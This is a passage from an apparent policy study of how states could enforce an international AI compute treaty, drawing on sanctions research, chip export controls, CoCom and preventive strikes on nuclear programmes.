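At least four studies before Drezner's found that successful sanctions involved the least cooperation, even though sanctions should work better when more states take part. Bargaining might explain this. Leading states may look for partners mainly in disputes so important that the target will never give way. A coalition may also unite around a principle, such as respect for borders, that leaves no room for compromise. Another possible explanation is poor enforcement, either because private traders evade the sanctions or because governments join and later drop out, which Drezner calls backsliding.

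Drezner found little sign that bargaining was to blame. Cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes, and sanctions in defence of sovereignty did not last longer than others. But an international organisation's support made a large difference. Without that support, targets conceded less to coalitions than to single states, and less still as cooperation increased. Concessions rose with cooperation when an organisation supported the sanctions, although Drezner's estimates imply that a leader with such support but only minor cooperation did slightly worse than one acting alone without it. Only 24 of the cases had an organisation's support, so these estimates are uncertain.

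Drezner concluded that targets hold out against large coalitions because they expect governments to drop out. Private evasion did not seem to be the main problem. If it were, larger coalitions without an organisation's support would have hurt their targets no more than a single state did. But targets lost about 1 per cent of national income when one state acted alone and 3.3 per cent when there was significant cooperation without an organisation. An organisation's support raised the loss only to 3.7 per cent, although the figures for middling coalitions are erratic.

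The American grain embargo against the Soviet Union shows how states can leave punishment to others. President Carter announced it in January 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days later, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to take over the lost American sales. According to Drezner, all of them thought they would be better off if the Soviet Union was punished. The Soviet government then offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina accepted. Australia and Canada soon sold more as well, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year. President Reagan ended the embargo three months after taking office.

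Argentina's decision is one of the clearest cases of second-order free riding on record. Australia and Canada seem to have given up on the embargo once Argentina had made it less useful, which looks more like an assurance game. A single bribe may be enough to break such a coalition.

Drezner thinks international organisations help mainly by keeping members confident in one another. They let members see that the others are still taking part, and they give ministers a reason to resist pressure from their own exporters. They can also pass on payments to wavering states, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. Drezner doubts that they can hold a coalition together by threatening deserters with further sanctions, because the remaining members would have little reason to carry out the threat once a state had left.

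An organisation's support may also discourage targets from retaliating. Mertens, in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, counted how often targets imposed sanctions of their own within a year. Without an organisation's support, the estimated risk was 1.0 per cent when the sender's economy was over a hundred times larger than the target's, and 12.2 per cent when it was less than a third of the target's size. With support, the risks were 1.3 and 1.7 per cent. This matters for an AI treaty because the United States and China, the states most likely to train systems above a compute ceiling, have larger economies than almost any state that might punish them.

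The estimates partly account for the possibility that weak states impose sanctions only when they expect no retaliation. Mertens also tried to correct for the possibility that organisations choose to support sanctions the target would have tolerated anyway, and the result held. However, the main analysis includes only 73 cases of retaliation, which Mertens inferred from their timing because governments often don't say that they are retaliating.

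### Sanctions-busting and missing cases

States that never joined a coalition can also undermine it by trading with the target. The political scientist Bryan Early distinguishes states that trade for profit from states that support the target for political reasons, as the Soviet Union supported Cuba. States that trade for profit are often allies of the state leading the sanctions. Japan and several Western European countries traded with Cuba despite the American embargo, and Dubai became a centre of trade with Iran. An ally has some protection from punishment because the leading state has other reasons to stay on good terms with it.

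Wei (2023), in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, found that a state is less likely to impose sanctions when it expects another state to help the target for geopolitical reasons. Free riding could also prevent sanctions. Martin points out that if every state waits for another to take the lead, nobody imposes sanctions and the case never enters the data. Studies of sanctions therefore miss the worst failures of collective punishment.

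Studies that count only imposed sanctions also miss some of the greatest successes, when a government gives in to the threat alone. In Walentek's 145 cases, the target gave way 78 times, and in 31 of those, or two in five, the threat was enough. Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, criticised earlier research for this omission and modelled the decision to impose sanctions together with their success.

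Large coalitions may also look ineffective because states form them for the hardest disputes. Suppose a state acting alone succeeds in 60 per cent of easy disputes and 10 per cent of hard ones, while a coalition succeeds in 70 per cent of easy disputes and 30 per cent of hard ones. Suppose also that states act alone in 40 easy disputes and 10 hard ones, and form coalitions in 10 easy disputes and 40 hard ones. Single states then succeed 25 times out of 50 and coalitions only 19 times, even though coalitions improve the odds in both kinds of dispute.

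Drezner's tests count against this explanation, since states cooperated no more often in the kinds of dispute one would expect to be hardest. But he could not directly observe how determined the target was. Walentek reports that in a newer and much larger collection of cases, which includes threats, joint sanctions succeeded more often than those of single states. Drezner's finding that coalitions do worse without an organisation may therefore partly reflect the cases he used, though the grain embargo shows that the backsliding he describes does occur.

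### Trade sanctions on Russia

About forty states imposed sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, including the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. Russia can veto UN Security Council sanctions, so these sanctions have no UN mandate. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn the invasion, but about a hundred of them imposed no sanctions. Any free riding outside the coalition was probably among these states.

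Turkey voted to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine and sold Ukraine armed drones, but it didn't join the sanctions, and its exports to Russia rose from less than 6 billion dollars in 2021 to almost 11 billion in 2023. Turkey also gets much of its gas from Russia, so joining could have cost it far more than it cost most countries. Turkey was free riding only if its participation would have been worth more to the whole group than it cost Turkey, and outsiders can't easily judge that.

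China abstained from the vote and has openly opposed the sanctions. Its trade with Russia grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024. It has shown little sign of wanting Russia punished, so it is an opponent of the sanctions rather than a free rider.

India abstained too, and Russia's share of India's oil imports rose from about 2 per cent to more than a third. Western governments wanted someone to buy the oil, even though India's purchases look like profiting from other countries' restraint. They introduced a price cap in December 2022 to reduce Russia's income while keeping its oil on the market, and American officials said at the time that India was free to buy it. The United States began to punish India for these purchases only in 2025, with the tariff described earlier.

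Free riding was clearer inside the coalition. Wei notes that the first sanctions left out Russian diamonds sold to Belgium, uranium sold to France and luxury goods exported by Italy. Germany rejected an embargo on Russian oil in April 2022 and accepted one a month later. These governments wanted Russia punished but tried to protect their own industries from the cost. The EU did not ban Russian diamonds until January 2024. In January 2026 it adopted a law to end imports of Russian liquefied gas at the start of 2027 and pipeline gas later that year. Hungary's government, by contrast, criticised the sanctions from early on and bargained for an exemption for pipeline oil.

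Western goods also kept reaching Russia through other countries. Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Armenia belong to a customs union with Russia, and EU exports to Kyrgyzstan rose about tenfold between 2021 and 2023. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only about 10 per cent lower than before the sanctions. Many of the companies that made these goods were based in the sanctioning countries, whose governments could have checked the companies' sales more strictly.

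The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan responded by drawing up a common list of the goods that mattered most to Russia's army and pressing transit countries to stop those goods from reaching Russia. Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain goods have had to forbid their customers to resell them to Russia. The United States also threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions, after which many Chinese and Turkish banks delayed or refused Russian payments. In June 2023 the EU gave itself the power to restrict exports to a whole country that served as a route to Russia, but the European Commission did not propose using it until February 2026. Such restrictions would also cost EU exporters legitimate sales.

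Even the United States, the leading state in the coalition, relaxed its sanctions when they became too expensive. In March 2026, the US Treasury temporarily allowed Indian refiners to buy Russian oil already at sea, after the conflict with Iran had disrupted oil exports from the Gulf. The coalition has still lasted far longer than the one behind the grain embargo. EU sanctions bind every member and can be renewed only by unanimous vote, which makes it hard for a government to leave quietly but gives each one a chance to demand exemptions.

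### UN sanctions on North Korea

The sanctions on North Korea began with much broader support. China and Russia voted for every resolution the Security Council passed in response to North Korea's nuclear and missile tests between 2006 and 2017. The strictest, passed in 2017, banned North Korean exports of coal, textiles and seafood, and limited the country's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. China, which accounts for about nine-tenths of North Korea's trade, showed how much pressure it could apply when it cut its imports from North Korea by almost 90 per cent in 2018.

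China's enforcement later weakened, but this is hard to explain as free riding, because no other state could have taken its place. China probably fears the collapse of North Korea's government more than North Korea's weapons, and so wants only limited pressure. Some smaller states are better examples. The resolutions required every country to send North Korean workers home by December 2019, but UN experts found some still working in Africa after that. Each host country could assume that its few workers made no difference.

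Russia turned against the sanctions on North Korea after it invaded Ukraine and began buying North Korean shells and missiles. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had reported on violations since 2009. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. Russia went further than a free rider, which would have let the panel continue and ignored its reports. It tried to stop the monitoring altogether while the experts were looking into its own arms purchases.

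In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue monitoring UN sanctions on North Korea. Its first report, in May 2025, said North Korea had sent Russia up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024. It also said Russia had supplied North Korea with more than a million barrels of refined oil in eight months, twice the annual limit. A second report, in October 2025, estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least 2.8 billion dollars in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024.

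The new team can publish evidence faster than the panel could, because it doesn't need agreement from Chinese or Russian experts. But a report that those experts had helped to write was harder for their governments to dismiss. The new team has no UN mandate, so states reluctant to act can treat its findings as the claims of North Korea's opponents. The sanctions remain in force because the United States, Britain or France could veto any attempt to lift them. The panel was easier to remove because its mandate expired every year. If the inspectors of an AI treaty also needed regular renewal, a state that was breaking the treaty, or profiting from another's violation, could end their work by blocking the renewal.

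## Whether a few chip-producing states can enforce the rule alone

States often drop out of joint sanctions, but this is less of a risk when a punishment needs only a few states. A handful of countries produce nearly all the world's advanced AI chips. If their refusal to sell could stop a violator, the other parties to an AI treaty could stay out of the punishment without weakening it much. This would contradict the dispensability premise, which holds that no single state's participation makes enough difference to justify what that state gives up.

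### When one state will act alone

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain by supplying some of the shared good even if no other member helped. In an intermediate group, no member would gain enough to act alone, but the group is small enough that members notice whether the others do their part, so they may supply the good if they coordinate. In a latent group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else. Nobody reacts when a member gives nothing, so members contribute only if they face selective incentives.

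The ten identical states in the example form an intermediate group. Each state's part in the sanctions adds 0.08 to the chance of success, so a state that joins gains only 0.8 from its own part and loses 2 by imposing the sanctions. But when it stays out, every other state also loses 0.8 and would notice. If one of the ten valued stopping the violation at 40 rather than 10, perhaps because it was the violator's main rival, its own part would be worth 0.08 × 40, or 3.2. It would then join without any pressure and come out 1.2 ahead. A state that values success at 10 would also join without pressure if its part added 0.4 to the chance of success, since it would gain 4 and lose 2.

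A state may be willing to punish alone without being able to achieve much. If the state that values success at 40 acts by itself, there is only an 8 per cent chance that the violator gives way. It therefore has good reason to recruit others, since each state that joins is worth 3.2 to it and will do so for a payment of just over 1.2. If it paid all nine other states, it would spend about 10.8 and end up with about 19, instead of the 1.2 it gains by acting alone. Real bargaining would be harder, because a government that would join for 1.2 can claim to need more.

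Without such payments, the nine stay out and gain 0.8 each at the large state's expense. If the state whose part adds 0.4 punishes alone instead, it nets 2 while the nine others get 4 each. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he didn't mean it as a moral judgement.

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains the same pattern in military spending. Suppose a large country would buy 100 units of defence on its own and a small one would buy 20. If they become allies and the defence protects both, the small country gets 100 units free, which is more than it wanted, so it may buy none. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent, although Luxembourg was much closer to the Soviet army. Portugal, one of the smallest economies in NATO, was one exception. It spent 7.7 per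 cent, largely because it was fighting colonial wars in Africa.

Olson and Zeckhauser expected the imbalance to shrink in an emergency. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American mobilisation added to Allied strength. Governments that saw a runaway AI system as a comparable danger might also keep contributing when a larger ally was already acting.

A few states may gain by acting together even when no single state would act alone. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free riding points out that some subgroup, perhaps much smaller than the whole, is likely to benefit even if only its members contribute. In the ten-state example, three states are enough. But their coalition lacks the internal stability a lasting cartel needs, and they may resent the many outsiders who contribute nothing.

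### Whether enforcement needs a dominant state

In the 1970s several scholars applied the idea of a privileged group to the world economy. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so deep because no country was both able and willing to keep markets open and lend in a crisis, as Britain was no longer able to and the United States was unwilling. He concluded in 1973 that "there has to be a stabilizer—one stabilizer". This idea became known as hegemonic stability theory, where a hegemon is a state much stronger than the rest.

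Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished two versions of the theory. In the benevolent version the hegemon bears the burden and everyone benefits, and in the coercive version it makes the others contribute. Both assume that the good is public and that the other states cannot organise themselves. Snidal disputed the second assumption. When a hegemon declines, a few middling states may realise that they can no longer rely on it and that they would gain enough from the good to supply it together. Snidal's models show that the group can then be better off than when the hegemon was at its strongest, with the burden more fairly divided.

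Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, agreed that American power had helped create the post-war economic institutions, but argued that they could outlast that power because such institutions are easier to maintain than to create. Keohane also noted that by the 1980s the United States had become less willing to define its interests in ways that suited Europe and Japan. A hegemon can therefore lose the will to enforce as well as the strength, and losing either would be enough to end the punishment.

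A very strong leader may also find it harder to get help. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) combines Olson's reasoning with a repeated game in which a leading state asks each member of a coalition for the same degree of effort. If one member shirks, they all stop contributing for several rounds. A small state's effort adds little to the public good, so the more the leader asks for, the larger a state must be to gain from staying.

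In simulations of a world with many small states, Stone and colleagues increased the leader's size from about a third to half of the other states' combined size. The leader asked for more effort, and contributing states' share of the others' combined resources fell from 44 to 32 per cent. With fewer and more equal states, their share fell from 62 to 54 per cent. A large leader also has trouble threatening its partners. If it stops supplying the good to punish one small shirker, it loses far more than the shirker added, so the shirker does not believe the threat.

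In the model, this weakness disappears if the leader can easily deny the benefit to states that do not contribute, because every state then contributes. A leader could easily deny access to AI chips, though not the safety that comes from stopping a dangerous training run. The United States came close to using chip access this way in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen allies nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips and capped sales to most other countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. A similar rule under an AI treaty could reserve unlimited access for states that joined in punishing violators.

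### Who holds which step in chip production

A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a few suppliers provide their most specialised machines and memory, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The table gives approximate shares for 2025.

| Step | Leading country and companies | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
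| Designing AI chips | United States (Nvidia, AMD, Google) | More than four-fifths |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns | Netherlands (ASML) | All |
| Fabricating the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | About nine-tenths |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | About four-fifths |
| Machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develop them | Japan (Tokyo Electron) | About nine-tenths |

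Japanese companies also make most of the light-sensitive chemicals. No country on the list could produce a leading AI chip alone. ASML's machines contain American light sources and German mirrors, and TSMC cannot run its factories without Dutch and Japanese equipment.

How many of these states have to refuse depends on what the violator wants. If it wants to make its own advanced chips, it needs every kind of machine and material, so one irreplaceable supplier can stop it. If it wants to buy finished chips, every seller has to refuse. *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* (Hovi, 1986) places these situations at opposite extremes, since the first requires only one contribution and the second requires everyone's.

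When one supplier's refusal is enough to enforce the rule, the suppliers face the volunteer's dilemma. If every supplier gains 10 when at least one refuses, and each one that refuses loses 2, the chance that nobody refuses is 9 per cent with three states and 17 per cent with ten.

Suppose instead that three chip-producing states can stop the violation with a probability of 0.8, but only if all three refuse to sell. Each nets 6 if all three take part and 0 if it leaves, so none has a reason to leave. The other seven states get 8 each without taking part, and their free riding does no harm. But a state that can ruin the embargo can also demand payment for not doing so. Olson saw this drawback in any scheme that needs everyone's agreement. The other nine states gain 68 between them, so a government that threatened to go on selling could demand a great deal.

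Only some chipmaking equipment is controlled by a single state. The Dutch government alone can keep a country from buying EUV machines. But Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with American companies in machines that deposit and etch thin layers of material, so a ban by only Japan or only the United States would mostly shift sales to the other country.

### The controls on China since 2022

The United States has tried to use this supply chain against China, though not in response to a violation of an AI treaty. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, without waiting for its allies. American manufacturers warned that Dutch and Japanese rivals would take their customers. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment that July, and in September the Netherlands began requiring licences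 for ASML's most advanced non-EUV machines. The Dutch government had kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, at American urging.

The American government acted alone for nine months, as expected of the most committed member of a privileged group. The delay before other states joined gave Chinese companies time to stock up on chipmaking equipment. Applied Materials, the largest American maker of such equipment, had warned that it could lose up to 2.5 billion dollars in sales in a year, but China's share of its sales rose from 27 per cent in 2023 to 37 per cent in 2024. The share rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024 at ASML, and from about a quarter to more than two-fifths within a year at Tokyo Electron.

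Chinese chipmakers were buying large numbers of older machines that the rules still allowed, so the controls lasted partly because they cost equipment makers little, at least at first. That they lasted is weak evidence that the Netherlands or Japan would accept a complete embargo, which by 2024 would have cost ASML more than a third of its sales.

China also retaliated. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Three months earlier it had told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, the American memory maker. American officials had reportedly asked South Korea to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking over Micron's sales. The two Korean companies stood to profit from a punishment aimed at an ally, much as Argentina had profited from the grain embargo.

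The United States combined persuasion with a legal claim to authority over some foreign products made with American technology, which works much like secondary sanctions. Its December 2024 restrictions on high-bandwidth memory covered Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron. A related rule on chipmaking machines exempted companies from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not companies from South Korea. Governments that joined could thus manage their own exports instead of having to follow Washington's rules.

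### American policy on chip sales in 2025 and 2026

The United States, which had led the export controls, then became less predictable than its partners. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits, and the company wrote off 4.5 billion dollars. The government reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent.

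Kindleberger's stabiliser maintains order because it benefits from order. Here the American government also stood to gain from each chip sale, which gave it a reason of its own not to punish. Officials defended the sales by arguing that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would be slower to build their own industry. That may be right for trade policy, but a country that depends on imported chips feels threatened by that dependence only if it believes the seller would one day stop selling.

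In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that China and Hong Kong had received only a "very small quantity" of the newly permitted H200 chips, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Kessler had pressed staff to approve the exports faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so the low sales did not come from official reluctance. The Chinese government had discouraged its companies from buying the H20 and wanted them to use Chinese chips.

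In November 2026, American policy again moved both towards and away from tighter chip controls. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that the government had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, shortly before Trump was due to meet President Xi. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) then reported that Nvidia had given up sales it was still allowed to make. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that, days after the tightening, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed.

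Chinese pressure has changed American export policy once before. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and after the two presidents met in October, each government suspended its measures for a year. If China broke an AI treaty, it could make the same threat to avoid punishment. The Netherlands and Japan would then have to wonder whether the United States would hold out, because if it gave way, they would have lost sales for nothing.

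### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated technology controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. CoCom grew to seventeen members, including Japan and almost all of NATO. Its members drew up common lists of controlled goods, and each could veto another's request for an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish a government.

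CoCom suffered from both opposition and free riding. During the Korean War its members adopted stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union. The British government thought the additional restrictions pointless, because China could get the goods through the Soviet Union. Britain dropped them in 1957 after failing to persuade the United States to relax them, and most other members soon did the same. In the 1970s the United States itself asked for more exceptions to CoCom's lists than any other member, which made it harder to refuse requests from others.

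Companies rather than governments committed the most notorious violation. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, which could use them to make quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controls. The companies disguised the machines as simpler models in their export papers. An employee of a Japanese trading firm reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but the Japanese ministry accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the affair became public only in 1987.

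The machines sold for about 17 million dollars. By some American estimates, regaining the lost advantage in submarine detection would cost billions, though Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived. One company can therefore undo the restraint of seventeen countries for a very small gain, and its government has little reason to look closely at the paperwork.

The United States penalized parties that had weakened a joint punishment. Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and barred the US government from buying most products from its parent company, Toshiba. Congress had considered banning all Toshiba products, but American firms that relied on the company's components lobbied against it. Japan and Norway tightened inspections and raised penalties for illegal exports. They responded to American pressure because they needed American protection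 and markets. A chip-producing state might not need these as badly in a dispute with another target.

No export-control body today lets members veto each other's exports, as CoCom did. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, lets each member decide what to export, and its members include Russia. Chip controls rest instead on separate understandings between governments. An AI treaty with a fixed list of restricted goods and a joint vote on exceptions would make it harder for one supplier to relax its rules quietly. A veto would also have stopped the H200 sales if another member had been willing to use it against the United States.

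### Limits of a chip embargo

Even a complete embargo may fail if the violator can make its own chips. Since 2022, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has produced fairly advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, by using older machines to expose each layer several times. This process is slower than EUV and produces more defective chips. China has plenty of electricity to run AI chips, but Huawei, its leading supplier, makes far fewer of them than Nvidia.

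Barnett writes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, and considers it unlikely that anyone will soon find a way to make AI chips without enormous factories. But each new restriction gives China's government another reason to pay for domestic production. The suppliers' power over buyers is likely to shrink as they use it, so a treaty would have to take effect while they still have it. Keeping some restrictions in reserve may help, because a country that can buy freely as long as it keeps the treaty has less reason to build an expensive industry of its own, provided it trusts the sellers.

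Smuggling is harder to stop than official sales. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Huawei also obtained more than two million chip components from TSMC by having another company order them. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no trace in the financial and supply records that inspectors would use to find them.

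Users do not need to import chips to use them. Under the old rules, a Chinese company that could not buy one of Nvidia's best processors could rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. Renting makes enforcement depend on many more states, because only a few countries produce advanced chips but dozens host data centres. If one of them turns a violator away, another can take its money, and each government can reason that one more customer makes no difference. Suppliers could reduce this risk by refusing chips to countries that do not check who rents them, or by selling chips with built-in locks.

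An embargo also leaves the violator with the chips it already has. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips secretly, or refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few can run it afterwards. An embargo can therefore slow or prevent a forbidden training run, but it will do little once the run has succeeded.

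Better algorithms shorten the delay. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose an embargo leaves a violator with a tenth of the computing power it would need today for a dangerous system. If the violator adds no chips, it will have enough after about two years and one month if algorithms improve threefold each year, or after about seven months if they improve sixtyfold.

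Researchers anywhere can make these improvements, and publication spreads them. Barnett therefore proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient or easier to spread over many small clusters. Chip suppliers cannot enforce such a restriction by withholding chips, because much of the relevant knowledge is in papers and in researchers' heads. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments could still correct a failure to enforce. They would have to do so before the violator's existing chips became enough for the prohibited training.

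### A violator inside the group

The chip-producing states are least able to punish one of their own. If the United States trained systems above the ceiling, ASML could stop servicing the machines in American factories, TSMC could stop making Nvidia's chips and the Korean companies could withhold memory. This would eventually slow American developers, but they already have more computing power than anyone else. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent.

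The other suppliers also depend on American protection. Suppose that Taiwan's refusal to make chips would add 0.4 to the chance that the United States gave way. In the ten-state example, this is worth 4 to Taiwan and 40 to the group. If Taiwan lost only 2 by refusing, it would refuse without being asked. But if refusing put American military support at risk, and Taiwan's government valued that loss at 20, it would keep making the chips. This would still be second-order free riding, since the group would gain more from the refusal than Taiwan lost. The other nine could in principle make up the difference of 16, but none of them could easily replace the American navy's protection.

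The United States could also retaliate through the supply chain. ASML's light sources come from California, and American companies make most of the software used to design advanced chips. American retaliation against a Dutch or Taiwanese embargo could therefore idle factories in both countries.

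## Preventive strikes by a single state

A state with a large enough stake can avoid the difficulties of an embargo by destroying the violator's facilities itself. Suppose one of the ten states in the example values stopping the violation at 40 rather than 10, and an attack on the violator's data centres would cost it 15 and have a 0.7 chance of success. Its expected gain from attacking alone is 13 (0.7 × 40 − 15), compared with 1.2 from imposing sanctions alone. The other nine states gain an expected 7 each, and their free riding does not weaken the attack. In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran's nuclear sites, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Israel was doing the "dirty work" for all of us.

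But a state that can act alone can ignore the harm it does to others. If the attack starts a war that lowers the payoff of each of the nine other states by 9, each ends up 2 worse off overall, and the ten together lose 5. The attacker still gains 13, so it goes ahead. The economist Martin Weitzman described a similar problem in climate engineering, where one country might cheaply cool the planet whether or not the others wanted it to. He called that country a free driver. States may therefore carry out too many strikes even if they impose too few sanctions.

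A preventive strike is meant to keep its target from developing a capability when the target is not about to attack, whereas a pre-emptive strike is meant to stop an imminent attack. No state has bombed a data centre to stop a training run, so the closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was inspecting the reactor. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that many policymakers and analysts therefore condemned the raid and saw it as an indictment of the whole effort to stop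 the spread of nuclear weapons. The Security Council condemned Israel unanimously, but Israel faced few consequences. The United States withheld some fighter jets from Israel for about two months.

Historians still disagree about how much the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the delay was substantial, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidir Hamza, who had worked on the programme, said that its staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the raid, though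 other Iraqi scientists have disputed his accounts.

Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors kept visiting the sites Iraq had declared but missed its secret programme. They discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

Israel's second raid, in September 2007, destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, expecting what he later called "severe blowback". Very little blowback followed. Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned the raid, which led some observers to conclude that other governments secretly welcomed it. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

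Syria never rebuilt the reactor, so this raid is the one most likely to have ended a programme. It did less to help inspectors. Syria bulldozed the site, apparently to hide what had been there, and the United States published its evidence only seven months after the attack. Inspectors visited once in 2008 and found traces of uranium. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

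### The attacks on Iran

Iran's programme was much larger and more dispersed. Israel attacked it from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June, bombing the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material, along with an unfinished reactor. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working.

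Estimates of the delay varied widely. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported within days that an early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at only a few months. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of years, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*. American agencies later settled on a figure in between. Before the attacks they thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards they put it at nine months to a year, a difference of about six months, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. These figures measure how fast Iran could build a bomb if it decided to, and the same agencies believed that it had stopped working on a warhead in 2003.

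The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign ended. This time they started a general war, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and aimed mostly at conventional forces, though Israel also hit several nuclear sites. The Miami Herald reported that by May, American intelligence had not changed its estimate of the time Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon. The most likely reason is that Iran still had its enriched uranium, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. The killing of senior nuclear scientists may have set the programme back further than the estimates suggest, but outsiders can't easily measure lost expertise.

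Other states divided over both campaigns. Britain, France and Germany did not join the bombing in 2025, but they had UN sanctions on Iran restored that September. In 2026 many governments and the UN secretary-general condemned the American and Israeli attack, while the Security Council condemned Iran for firing missiles at its Gulf neighbours. Iran also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes, and this raised fuel prices for countries that had no say in the decision to attack. The Pentagon put American military spending on the war at 48.3 billion dollars by November.

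The strikes did the most harm to inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025, and a week after the fighting stopped Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium. When the war began, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and it had verified all but 8 kilograms of that. It has since been unable to say where the uranium is.

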